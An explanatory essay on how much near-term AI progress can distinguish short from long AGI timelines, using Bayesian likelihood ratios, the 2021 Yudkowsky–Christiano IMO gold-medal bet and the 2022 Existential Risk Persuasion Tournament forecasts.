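# How well near-term AI progress separates short from long AGI timelines

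## What makes an observation tell two timeline forecasts apart

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI that could do nearly all the cognitive work people do. When it will arrive, if it ever does, is among the most disputed questions about AI, and a person's answer is called their AGI timeline. Some people expect AGI within a few years, others around the middle of the century or later. People with short and long timelines often forecast similar results for the next year or two, and a result that both groups expected does little to settle their disagreement.

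### Timelines and the two camps

A timeline is a probability distribution over arrival dates, perhaps with some probability left for "never", and a single quoted year can summarise it badly. For example, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published a scenario called *AI 2027*, and seven months later they added a note to prevent misunderstandings. They clarified that 2027 had been their mode, the single most likely year, and that their medians, the years by which they gave AGI an even chance, were somewhat later. These are consistent because a distribution with a long right tail peaks before it reaches its halfway point. If 2028 arrives without AGI, such a forecast loses some credibility but is not refuted.

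Forecasters with short timelines put most of their probability on AGI arriving within about ten years, while those with long timelines put most of it later. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has short timelines. In its 10 November 2026 forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the forecasters thought that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive during 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development by much. This milestone is reached roughly when an AI company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. The forecasters also gave a 35 to 65% chance that an AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028.

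The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is the natural example for the long-timeline camp. It is an ongoing survey of AI scientists, industry figures, economists and others, together with superforecasters (generalists with a proven record in short-range forecasting tournaments). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the April and May 2026 round, in which the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100. If it does, the median expert put the chance of its arriving by 2039 at 25%, by 2050 at 50% and by 2065 at 75%. Multiplying these medians gives an approximate overall chance of 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

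These forecasts differ partly because they answer different questions. The institute's AGI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. More than half of the panel must also agree that it exists. The AI Futures Project sets no cost limit, which makes its milestone easier to reach, but it requires performance above top experts, which makes it harder. These differences seem unlikely to explain a gap between roughly even odds by the end of 2027 and a one-in-five chance by 2039. The panel also answered half a year earlier, and its members may have changed their views since.

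Sorting forecasters into two camps simplifies their views. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) broke down the variation in experts' forecasts across all its questions and found that about half came from each expert's own uncertainty and the other half from disagreement between experts. Some members of a panel therefore belong in the camp opposite its median, and nearly everyone in either camp gives the rival view some weight.

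### Bayes' rule in odds form

How much should an observation move someone who gives weight to both views? Write S for the hypothesis that AGI comes within ten years, L for the hypothesis that it comes later, and E for something observed in the meantime. Bayes' rule in its odds form is then

P(S given E) / P(L given E) = (P(S) / P(L)) × (P(E given S) / P(E given L))

The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, what the person believed before the observation. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if S is true divided by its probability if L is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* explains that the likelihood of a hypothesis on some evidence is how strongly the hypothesis predicts that evidence, not how probable the hypothesis is. An observation is diagnostic when its likelihood ratio is far from 1 in either direction.

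*Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) illustrates the arithmetic with a medical example. One patient is sick for every four who are healthy, and a test comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy. A positive result therefore has a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises the odds that a patient is sick from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of about 43%.

The same calculation works for an AI benchmark (the figures are invented). If short timelines are right, there is a 90% chance that some AI system passes it next year; if long timelines are right, the chance is 75%. If a system does pass, the ratio is 0.90 / 0.75, or 1.2, and a person who began at even odds moves to about 55% confidence in short timelines. The medical test and the benchmark both come out positive 90% of the time when the first hypothesis is true, so they differ as evidence only in how likely a positive result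 is when that hypothesis is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* makes the general point that evidence supports a hypothesis by undermining its competitors. A pass hardly undermines long timelines, because people who hold them already thought it 75% likely.

A miss would have been stronger evidence. It has a 10% chance under short timelines and a 25% chance under long ones, so it would favor long timelines by 2.5 to 1 and lower the same person's probability of short timelines from 50% to about 29%. But both sides think a miss is unlikely, and the person at even odds gives it a 17.5% chance.

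Two people can agree on these ratios and still disagree about AGI. After a pass, someone who began at 10% for short timelines moves to about 12%, and someone who began at 90% moves to between 91% and 92%. One such result barely narrows the gap between them, but ratios from independent observations multiply, so many small ones can together make a noticeable difference.

Comparing people's published forecasts tends to understate how diagnostic a question is, because a forecaster's stated probability for the benchmark is usually a weighted average over both hypotheses. Suppose one forecaster gives short timelines 80%, another gives them 20%, and both accept the conditional figures above, 90% for a pass if timelines are short and 75% if they are long. The first should then forecast a pass at 87% and the second at 78%. These forecasts are closer together than the 90% and 75% used in Bayes' rule.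 The understatement is small when each side is nearly certain of its view and large when both are unsure.

### What a forecaster can expect in advance

The benchmark case has a feature that holds generally. Before the result is in, the person at even odds expects a small move up with high probability and a large move down with low probability, and the two balance exactly:

0.825 × 54.5% + 0.175 × 28.6% = 50%

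In his essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky named the rule that a forecaster's prior probability must equal the average of their possible posterior probabilities, weighted by how likely they think each observation is. A rational forecaster therefore cannot expect new evidence to move their estimate in a particular direction on average. Someone who is confident that next year's results will shorten their timeline should shorten it today.

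Yudkowsky gives the example of Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of women accused of witchcraft. If an accused woman fled, her accusers took that as proof of guilt, and if she stayed, they said the devil had detained her. Spee saw enough cases to notice that the verdict was the same whatever the woman did, but someone watching a single trial would have heard only one of these arguments. People on both sides of the AI timelines debate can make the same mistake and hold on to their view whatever the evidence. Someone who expects short timelines can count a passed benchmark as confirmation of fast progress and a missed one as a brief delay. Someone who expects long timelines can count a miss as proof that the technology has hit its limits and a pass as proof that the benchmark measured nothing important.

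Writing predictions down beforehand protects against this, provided they cover the years before AGI as well as AGI itself. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, forecast what it calls "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but says a more precise forecast with intermediate predictions would have been better. An arrival date alone assigns no probabilities to earlier events, so it gives no likelihoods to compare with another forecast's.

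The conservation rule covers only what a forecaster can expect while still unsure which hypothesis is true. Given the truth, evidence does tend to move the forecaster toward it. Bayesian Spectacles' *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result* shows this with two models that start at 50% each. The true model has an expected posterior of 60%, and it would fall to 40% on average if its rival were true. The shift in the benchmark example is much smaller. After waiting a year for that one question to resolve, a forecaster who started at even odds will on average give short timelines a probability of about 52% if they are in fact right, and about 48% if long timelines are right.

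A forecaster may also expect new data to reduce their uncertainty without knowing whether it will shorten or lengthen their timeline, though even this reduction is expected only on average. In a reply on its blog, the AI Futures Project said that a year of new data should narrow its forecast in expectation, but that the forecast could easily widen if timelines came to look longer, because the probability would then be spread over more years.

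The more the two sides' predictions about a result differ, the more we can expect the result to change someone's mind. Researchers who choose forecasting questions measure a version of this as "value of information". A result's impressiveness matters here only to the extent that the two sides disagreed about whether it would happen.

### Surprises that both camps share

So a result can be surprising without favoring either forecast. The table lists four kinds of observation, again with invented figures, for someone who starts at even odds.

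| Observation | Chance if short timelines are right | Chance if long timelines are right | Likelihood ratio if it happens | Belief in short timelines if it happens | Belief in short timelines if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both camps expect it | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 55% | 29% |
| It surprises both equally | 5% | 5% | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| It surprises both, the long-timeline camp more | 20% | 5% | 4 | 80% | 46% |
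| It surprises the long-timeline camp only | 60% | 10% | 6 | 86% | 31% |

The observation in the second row would not move the odds between the camps even if it were an astonishing achievement, while the one in the last row could move them even if it were quite dull. In an intermediate case, which is probably common in practice, everybody is surprised but some are more surprised than others, and the ratio can be substantial.

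Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found this kind of unequal surprise when he scored forecasts against eighteen months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. This supports short timelines to some extent, but the groups do not match the short- and long-timeline camps neatly. In the spring 2026 panel survey, the superforecasters' median year for AGI was 2047, slightly earlier than the experts' 2050.

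A result that surprises both camps can still change both their timelines. Each camp's forecast covers a range of more detailed scenarios, and an unexpected result can favour the faster scenarios in both ranges. Both camps then bring their dates forward but disagree as much as before.

It can be hard to tell which kind of surprise has occurred, as it was in November 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to imply a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own forecasting model had given less than 4% to a speed-up that large by November, so the result surprised the short-timeline camp. Among other responses, Lifland and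 colleagues kept only the model runs that matched METR's estimate, and these had a median date of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. That update compares only the short-timeline camp's own scenarios. How far the report separates the two camps also depends on the probability that a long-timeline forecaster would have given such a speed-up in August. If that probability were 1%, against 4% for the short-timeline camp, the likelihood ratio would be four to one in favor of short timelines, but if it were also 4%, the report would not separate the camps at all.

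The same report changed other readers' views very little. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI means recursive self-improvement, AI building better AI), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that he had made only minor updates, having already made the major ones, and that he was surprised so many people were surprised.

Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), so most readers saw METR's conclusion but little of the data behind it. The relevant likelihoods are therefore the chances that METR would reach that conclusion under each hypothesis, including by mistake. The possibility of a mistake moves the likelihood ratio closer to 1.

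### The claim and how it could fail

The claim under examination has two parts. The first is that the short- and long-timeline camps' near-term forecasts overlap, so most results of the next year or two have likelihood ratios close to 1. The second is that the decisive evidence comes late, meaning shortly before AGI would arrive if the short-timeline camp is right, with little time left to act on it. The first part could be true and the second false if the forecasts overlapped for a year and then diverged widely, well before anyone expects AGI.

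People can nearly agree about AI progress in the near term and still differ by years about the next threshold. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long a software task, measured in human working time, AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The median answers were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the general public. Their median dates for eight-hour tasks at the same success rate were 2030, 2028 and 2037, respectively. These groups are not the short- and long-timeline camps, so the survey suggests only that the camps' near-term forecasts could overlap in the same way.

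Both parts are empirical, however, and Bayes' rule guarantees neither. The first fails if someone finds questions that resolve within a year or two and to which the camps assign clearly different probabilities. The second fails if such a question resolves early and the answer has a large likelihood ratio. In November 2026, people on both sides thought telling evidence had already arrived. Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google contradict the fast forecasts. According to him, the length of real research tasks that AI completed at OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than either the *AI 2027* scenario or extrapolations from METR's benchmark had predicted. His critique uses little if any data from Anthropic, where METR had found the acceleration, so the two findings may describe different companies and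 different kinds of work.

They also have different implications for the second part of the claim. If the AI Futures Project has read METR's report correctly, strong evidence for short timelines appeared perhaps a year before the event, which is roughly what "late" means. If Naam is right, strong evidence for long timelines has appeared many years before AGI, and the second part is false.

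## The Mathematical Olympiad gold medal: a bet of 2021 and its result

In the autumn of 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano published a long discussion of how abruptly AI would advance. Yudkowsky expects advanced AI to kill everyone, while Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expects a more gradual transition. They looked for predictions about the next few years on which they differed, and found few. One became a bet on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky won, but the result favored his view by a ratio of only 2 to 1.

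### Why the two models agreed about the near term

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about the speed of take-off, meaning how quickly AI would go from moderately useful to far more capable than people. They were not arguing about the date of AGI, which two people could agree on while disagreeing about take-off. The two questions are still related, because people who expect a slow take-off usually also expect AI's large effects to come later, as Yudkowsky pointed out.

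In a 2018 essay on take-off speeds, Christiano predicted that world output would double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He reasoned that developers would build somewhat weaker AI before the most powerful kind, and that the weaker AI would already be very valuable. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky rejected this prediction and said he expected "world GDP to stay on trend up until the world ends abruptly".

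Yudkowsky thought that a small improvement in a system's design could make a huge difference to what it does. He compared this to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron produces 0.999 more on average but grows exponentially if it produces 1.001. He also argued that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain technology that humans have, but far less than 10% of humans' effect on the world. Christiano argued in his essay that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers will make each system as useful as they can, so AI's usefulness should rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky replied that regulation and slow adoption would stop weaker AI from transforming the economy in any case.

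The two models differ most about the last few years before very powerful AI arrives, when Christiano expects an economic boom and Yudkowsky does not. Until then, both allow AI to keep improving while the economy grows much as usual. A year of ordinary growth in the 2020s therefore fits both models equally well if Christiano's boom has not started yet.

This made it hard to find anything to bet on. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, posted in February 2022, Christiano wrote that they had also looked for claims that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, but had found no clean disagreement that would resolve "before the end of days". In a comment below the post, Yudkowsky named three things that he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own: ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, a four-year doubling of the world economy before the world ends, and $10 trillion spent on training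 a single AI model. Christiano did not expect many such programmers, and he did not expect such spending until after the main danger from AI had passed. He was willing to bet on growth, and gave a 25% chance to four consecutive years of real growth above 10% before 2045. But Yudkowsky could hardly win that bet before 2045 unless the world was about to end, when the winnings would be of little use to him.

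### The bet and the other forecasts

The IMO is an annual contest in which high-school students have two sessions of four and a half hours each to solve six problems worth a total of 42 points. In the 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky said he would not be at all surprised if an AI won gold in 2024, and he gave at least a 16% chance that an AI would be able to win gold by the end of 2025. He objected to one condition of the IMO Grand Challenge, an existing call for an AI that could win gold. The challenge required developers to release the AI as open source before the contest, and he said a prediction could fail on that condition even if the capability existed.

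Christiano gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at any of the four contests from 2022 to 2025, and an 8% chance that an AI would win gold. He had raised his estimate after looking up past problems and medal thresholds. An AI could win gold without solving the hardest problem, and he thought one of the four contests would probably have an easy set of problems.

Under the final terms, an AI built before the contest had to win gold within the contest's time limits. Christiano treated Yudkowsky's figure as exactly 16%. They staked no money, only what Christiano called epistemic credit. He measured this in bits, where one bit doubles the weight of one forecaster relative to the other:

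- If an AI wins gold, Yudkowsky gains log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit.
- If no AI wins gold, Christiano gains log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits.

Since both men thought a gold medal unlikely, neither could expect the bet to show much. By his own probability, Yudkowsky stood to gain about 0.05 bits on average, and Christiano about 0.04 by his. Christiano said a bigger portfolio of bets would have been better. He also invited Yudkowsky to state a higher probability in advance, which would have earned Yudkowsky more credit if an AI won gold and lost him more if it didn't.

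Other forecasters also thought an early gold unlikely. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median superforecaster predicted that an AI would first win gold in 2035, while the median domain expert, drawn from specialists in AI and other risks, predicted 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters gave a 2.3% probability to the outcome that occurred, and domain experts gave 8.6%.

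### The gold medals of July 2025

On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had scored 35 of the 42 points at that year's IMO, exactly the threshold for gold. Two days later Google DeepMind announced the same score for a version of its Gemini Deep Think model. Both models solved the first five problems but not the sixth.

The blog post *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes both companies on how their models achieved gold-medal scores. OpenAI's model worked under the students' time limits, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. OpenAI arranged its own grading, in which three former IMO medallists marked each proof independently and then agreed on a score. Official IMO graders marked Google's entry, and the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed its score. Google had given its model a collection of good solutions to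 mathematics problems and some general hints about IMO problems, and the model could explore several lines of reasoning in parallel.

These conditions were much closer to the students' than those in 2024, when Google DeepMind reached silver level with more specialized systems. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, recalled that people translated that year's problems into formal mathematical language by hand, and that the systems spent up to three days on some of them. The silver did not count in Yudkowsky's favor under the bet. Christiano had said in advance that he thought bronze or silver was much more likely than gold, and that neither would change his views.

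Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* describes two further entries in 2025 that still needed specially written problems and days of computing. The start-up Harmonic produced formal proofs for five problems, and ByteDance solved four.

The mathematician Terence Tao warned against simple comparisons between AI systems and students, because a result can depend heavily on how much time a system gets and on whether someone selects its best attempts. He declined to comment on self-reported results when the company had not disclosed its method beforehand. But the bet required only one gold, so doubts about OpenAI's grading do not change who won. The open-source condition could have changed the outcome, because neither company had released its model before the contest.

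### How far the gold moves the odds

The likelihood ratio for the bet is 16 / 8, or 2, in Yudkowsky's favor. For the tournament it is 8.6 / 2.3, or about 3.7, in favor of the domain experts over the superforecasters. The table shows how much each ratio raises an observer's confidence in the side that gave gold the higher probability.

| Observer's starting odds on that side | Starting confidence | After a ratio of 2 (the bet) | After a ratio of 3.7 (the tournament) |
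|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 against | 9% | 17% | 27% |
| Even | 50% | 67% | 79% |
| 10 to 1 in favor | 91% | 95% | 97% |

An observer who trusted Christiano over Yudkowsky at 10 to 1 still trusts him at 5 to 1 after Christiano lost the bet. The gold medal was a great surprise by the standards of 2021, but it surprised both men. If no AI had won gold, an observer who started at even odds would have moved only to 52% in Christiano's favor. The two ratios describe the same event, so an observer should not multiply them as if they were separate evidence.

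Christiano first wrote that someone who had given him and Yudkowsky equal weight should now give Yudkowsky twice as much, but even a factor of 2 may be too much. A reader objected that a factor of about 1.05 would be more reasonable, since neither man had spent much effort on the question. Christiano largely agreed and moved his suggestion to a footnote. He said the bet compared the results of a few hours' thought by each man, while observers want to know whose model of AI is right.

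The 2025 problems were also unusually favorable to AI. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, which put five of the problems between 5 and 25 and the sixth at 50. Only one other contest since 2000 had included five problems that easy. Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 from the US national olympiad, so Epoch AI concluded that the gold showed better reliability but little new ability. Easy problems make a gold more likely whichever man's model is right, so someone who knows the problems were easy should update less than someone who knows only that an AI won gold.

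However, *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* argues that the method mattered more than the medal. Many people had expected a specialized system to win gold eventually, but OpenAI said it had used a general-purpose language model. If that is right, the bet did not cover the most surprising part of the result, and neither man had given a probability for it.

How much the gold should change someone's view also depends on what they already expected, and forecasts had changed a great deal since 2021. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes a tally in which the median predicted date for an AI gold was 2043 in July 2021, 2029 a year later and 2026 by July 2024. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market on the bet, stood above 80% at one point in the months before the 2025 contest. People who had already changed their views because of the 2024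 silver and other progress should not apply the full factor of 2 again for the gold.

### What the bettors concluded

These ratios compare forecasters, so they bear on AGI dates only indirectly. In the tournament, the domain experts also gave AGI by 2030 a higher probability than the superforecasters did, 9% against 1%, so the gold gives some support to the group with shorter timelines. As for the bet, Christiano said in advance that a gold would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%. Transformative AI usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, which is not quite the same as AGI.

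Going from 25% to 40% changes the odds from 1:3 to 2:3, again a likelihood ratio of 2. Combined with his 8% for gold, these figures imply that he gave gold about a 13% chance if transformative AI was going to arrive by 2040 and about 6% if it was not. Four contests without a gold should then have lowered his 25% only to about 24%.

Christiano said that a gold would also raise his probability of a fast take-off from 30% to perhaps 50%, multiplying the odds by about 2.3, and would suggest that his error bars were too narrow. But he did not think the bet tested most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky. He thought it mainly tested his intuition about a field in which he had never worked. He also thought it would provide little evidence about whether progress is smooth in areas where many people compete, because few had invested in automated theorem proving.

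He had promised to update somewhat less if an AI won gold in only some of the years and could not solve the hardest problems, which is roughly what happened. The hardest problem of 2025, under his rule for choosing it, was the sixth, and neither model solved it. Yudkowsky had given no probability for the hardest problem, so there is no likelihood ratio to compare with the one for gold.

A commenter on Christiano's post reported that the Manifold market resolved to yes, "with Paul confirming". Neither man seems to have published an account of how the gold medal changed his views, so Christiano's promises from 2022 are the closest thing to a stated conclusion. Another commenter had by then lost track of which models had produced the disagreement.

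## The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which collected forecasts from 169 people on 172 questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons and climate change. Some questions resolved within three years, and others run to 2100. The institute designed the tournament mainly to study catastrophe and extinction, but participants also forecast AI benchmarks and the arrival of AGI. Their answers therefore give some idea of whether people who disagree about the distant future also disagree about the next few years.

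### How the tournament worked

The tournament ran from June to 31 October 2022, ending a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI timeline forecasts with the institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The experts came from several fields, and the institute calls them "domain experts" only on questions in their own field.

Participants went through four stages, in the general order described in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). They first made forecasts alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Later the organisers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for a second debate, after which everyone submitted individual forecasts again. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill was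 supposed to help participants converge on good predictions.

Paying people for accuracy is difficult when a question resolves in 2100. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) lists slow feedback and the lack of good proxies for long-run outcomes among the reasons ordinary forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly. The XPT therefore tried paying bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive rationales and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts.

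The second half of that bonus comes from reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for accurately predicting other people's forecasts. If a forecaster expects the others to be well informed and careful, the best guess at their answer should be close to the best guess at the truth. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Reciprocal Scoring* by randomly assigning some forecasters to predict other people's forecasts and others to predict outcomes that could be checked. The two groups were equally accurate, and both did better than a control group. However, the method also rewards a forecaster for anticipating a mistake that everyone shares.

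This weakness affects how to read one of the tournament's results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reports that the participants who best predicted others' views also gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction. Predicting others' views well could be a sign of better judgment, but someone with typical views who assumes that others share them will also score well, without knowing anything more about the risks.

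Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. The format may be part of the reason. According to comments below the announcement, 51% of experts and 19% of superforecasters dropped out. One participant recalled that he often waited more than a week for feedback from a dozen mostly anonymous users, and by then had forgotten most of his own reasoning. The experts were also not a random sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common, compared with 9% of superforecasters.

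### Near and distant forecasts compared

The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% among domain experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The gap between experts and superforecasters, in percentage points, was larger for AI than for any other risk.

Their shorter-range forecasts differed much less. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the participants most and least worried about AI and found "surprisingly high levels of agreement on 45 shorter-run indicators", according to a passage that a reader quotes below the institute's announcement. Most of the published figures instead group participants by expertise, which is not the same division, although the experts worried more on average.

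The table compares short-range and long-range AI forecasts. The three benchmarks are MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). Their figures are the probabilities each group gave to the result that later occurred.

| Forecast | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
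|---|---|---|---|
| Actual result on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Actual result on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Actual result on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Nick Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 9% | 9 |
| Nick Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 46% | 2.2 |
| Nick Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 87% | 1.2 |
| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |

The AGI question asked whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on advanced AI, would affirm by 2030, 2050 and 2100 that AGI existed. The gap between the experts' and superforecasters' probabilities, in percentage points, is smallest for 2030, largest for 2050 and smaller again for 2100. The experts' probability for 2030 is nine times the superforecasters', but only because both are small, at 9% and 1%. If Bostrom affirms AGI by then, the result will favor the experts by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it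 will favor the superforecasters only slightly, by about 1.09 to 1. A "no" in 2050 would favor them by about 1.5 to 1.

Both groups expect AGI by 2100, so most of their disagreement about extinction must come from something else. If AI could cause extinction only after AGI arrives, dividing each group's median probability of extinction from AI by its median probability of AGI gives a rough chance of extinction, given AGI by 2100, of 3.4% for the experts and 0.5% for the superforecasters. These estimates differ by a factor of about seven, while the groups' probabilities of AGI by 2100 differ by a factor of only 1.2. The calculation is crude, because different numbers of people answered the two questions and an earlier AGI leaves more years in which extinction could happen. Still, someone's extinction forecast is a poor guide to when they expect AGI.

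Samples for the AGI question were also small. Hadshar reports that the 9% comes from only five domain experts. The median among all the experts who answered, between 12 and 15 people, was 3%. Figures from such small samples can be unstable. On another question in the tournament, five domain experts gave a median chance of 25% that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100. In a survey after the tournament, 23 domain experts gave 5%.

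Forecasts also depended on how the question was worded. In the same survey, superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labor or an equally profound transformation. Yet superforecasters in the tournament had given a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. They may have thought he would accept much less as AGI, or answered more casually when no reward depended on their answers.

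The extinction figures deserve even more caution. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director said that nobody knows how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events. In the institute's survey of the general public, people who answered in odds gave extinction risks six orders of magnitude lower than people who answered in percentages. An institute employee thought the effect would be weaker among the tournament's participants, but the tournament did not test this.

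Neither the superforecasters nor the experts as a whole had short timelines. Participants also forecast when a single "advanced AI" system would pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer expert questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn a particular Atari game quickly. The median date was 2060 for superforecasters and 2046 for experts. One team mentioned a few members whose own medians fell within a decade, but the group medians don't reflect them. Samotsvety, a separate team of forecasters, gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030 in January 2023, using a definition based on a demanding Turing test. The tournament therefore compares people with long timelines to people with somewhat longer ones. People with short timelines might have differed more from the superforecasters, even about the near term.

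### Fear of being scored, or models that part later

Participants who agreed about the near future still disagreed a lot about the distant one. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that strong proponents of AI risk made especially extreme long-range forecasts, but not especially extreme short-range ones. The paper attributes this to accountability. People look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, but the prospect of an embarrassing score restrains them. A wild forecast for 2024 could soon embarrass a participant, while one for 2100 carried little such risk.

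As support for this explanation, they noted that four months of discussion changed neither side's views much, even though participants could earn money for sharing good arguments. That would be puzzling if participants had been weighing evidence as ideal Bayesians. The strong proponents also overestimated the long-range AI risk that other participants would forecast.

These findings are consistent with the explanation but don't establish it. People who find an argument compelling often overestimate how many others do, whether or not the argument is good. Participants may also not have changed their minds because they already knew the main arguments, or because slow comment threads are poorly suited to changing minds. The lack of scoring applies equally to sceptics, who can put the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at almost zero without fear of an early correction.

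A rival reading is that both sides reported honest models which really do agree at first and part later. One of the tournament's teams made this argument about growth curves. An S-shaped curve looks exponential in its early phase, so early data do not show where it will bend. Take a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year, and compare it with one that starts at the same rate but levels off at 1,000:

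- After two years, the second quantity is 0.3% below the first.
- After five years, it is 3% below.
- After ten years, it is about half as large.
- After fifteen years, the first has reached about 32,800 and the second 970.

If measurements of AI progress are uncertain by more than a few per cent, five years of data would not be enough to distinguish these curves. The two forecasters could honestly agree about year five and disagree about year fifteen.

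The written rationales also contain the kind of disagreement that would fit this reading. One team attributed its members' different AGI dates mainly to whether they extrapolated from the previous year or two of progress or considered AI's whole history, with its many failed predictions. Other participants disagreed about whether training larger models on more data would be enough for AGI or a further breakthrough was needed. People who disagree about that can still give similar forecasts for next year's models.

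If people softened their short-range forecasts because they expected to be scored, some of the near-term agreement was artificial, and their real expectations could have been tested sooner. If they exaggerated their long-range forecasts because they didn't expect to be scored, some of the long-range disagreement was artificial instead. If both sets of forecasts reflected what people honestly expected, the agreement and the disagreement are both real, and near-term questions cannot settle the long-range disagreement, however carefully they are scored. Comparing scored and unscored short-range forecasts from the same people would help separate these possibilities, but the pattern that Karger and colleagues found is compatible with all of them.

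Their finding is also about AI risk, so it does not automatically apply to AGI dates. People forecasting AGI dates have the same incentive, since a forecast for 2050 also goes unscored for decades. But the participants disagreed much less about whether AGI would arrive this century than about whether AI would cause extinction, so there was less long-range disagreement that the lack of scoring could explain. The growth-curve argument applies more directly to AGI dates because it is about what AI will be able to do.

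### What happened when the first questions resolved

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes, and the Forecasting Research Institute published a report on them that September, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The questions covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, bioweapons and nuclear weapons. Superforecasters and domain experts had both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the actual outcomes on the three benchmarks in the table and the Olympiad gold, and domain experts had given 24.6%.

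Across all 38 questions, however, the groups were almost equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. For comparison, educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

The experts did much better than the superforecasters on the AI benchmarks but no better overall, partly because they did worse on other questions. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, for example, and the experts were more so. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and superforecasters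 expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

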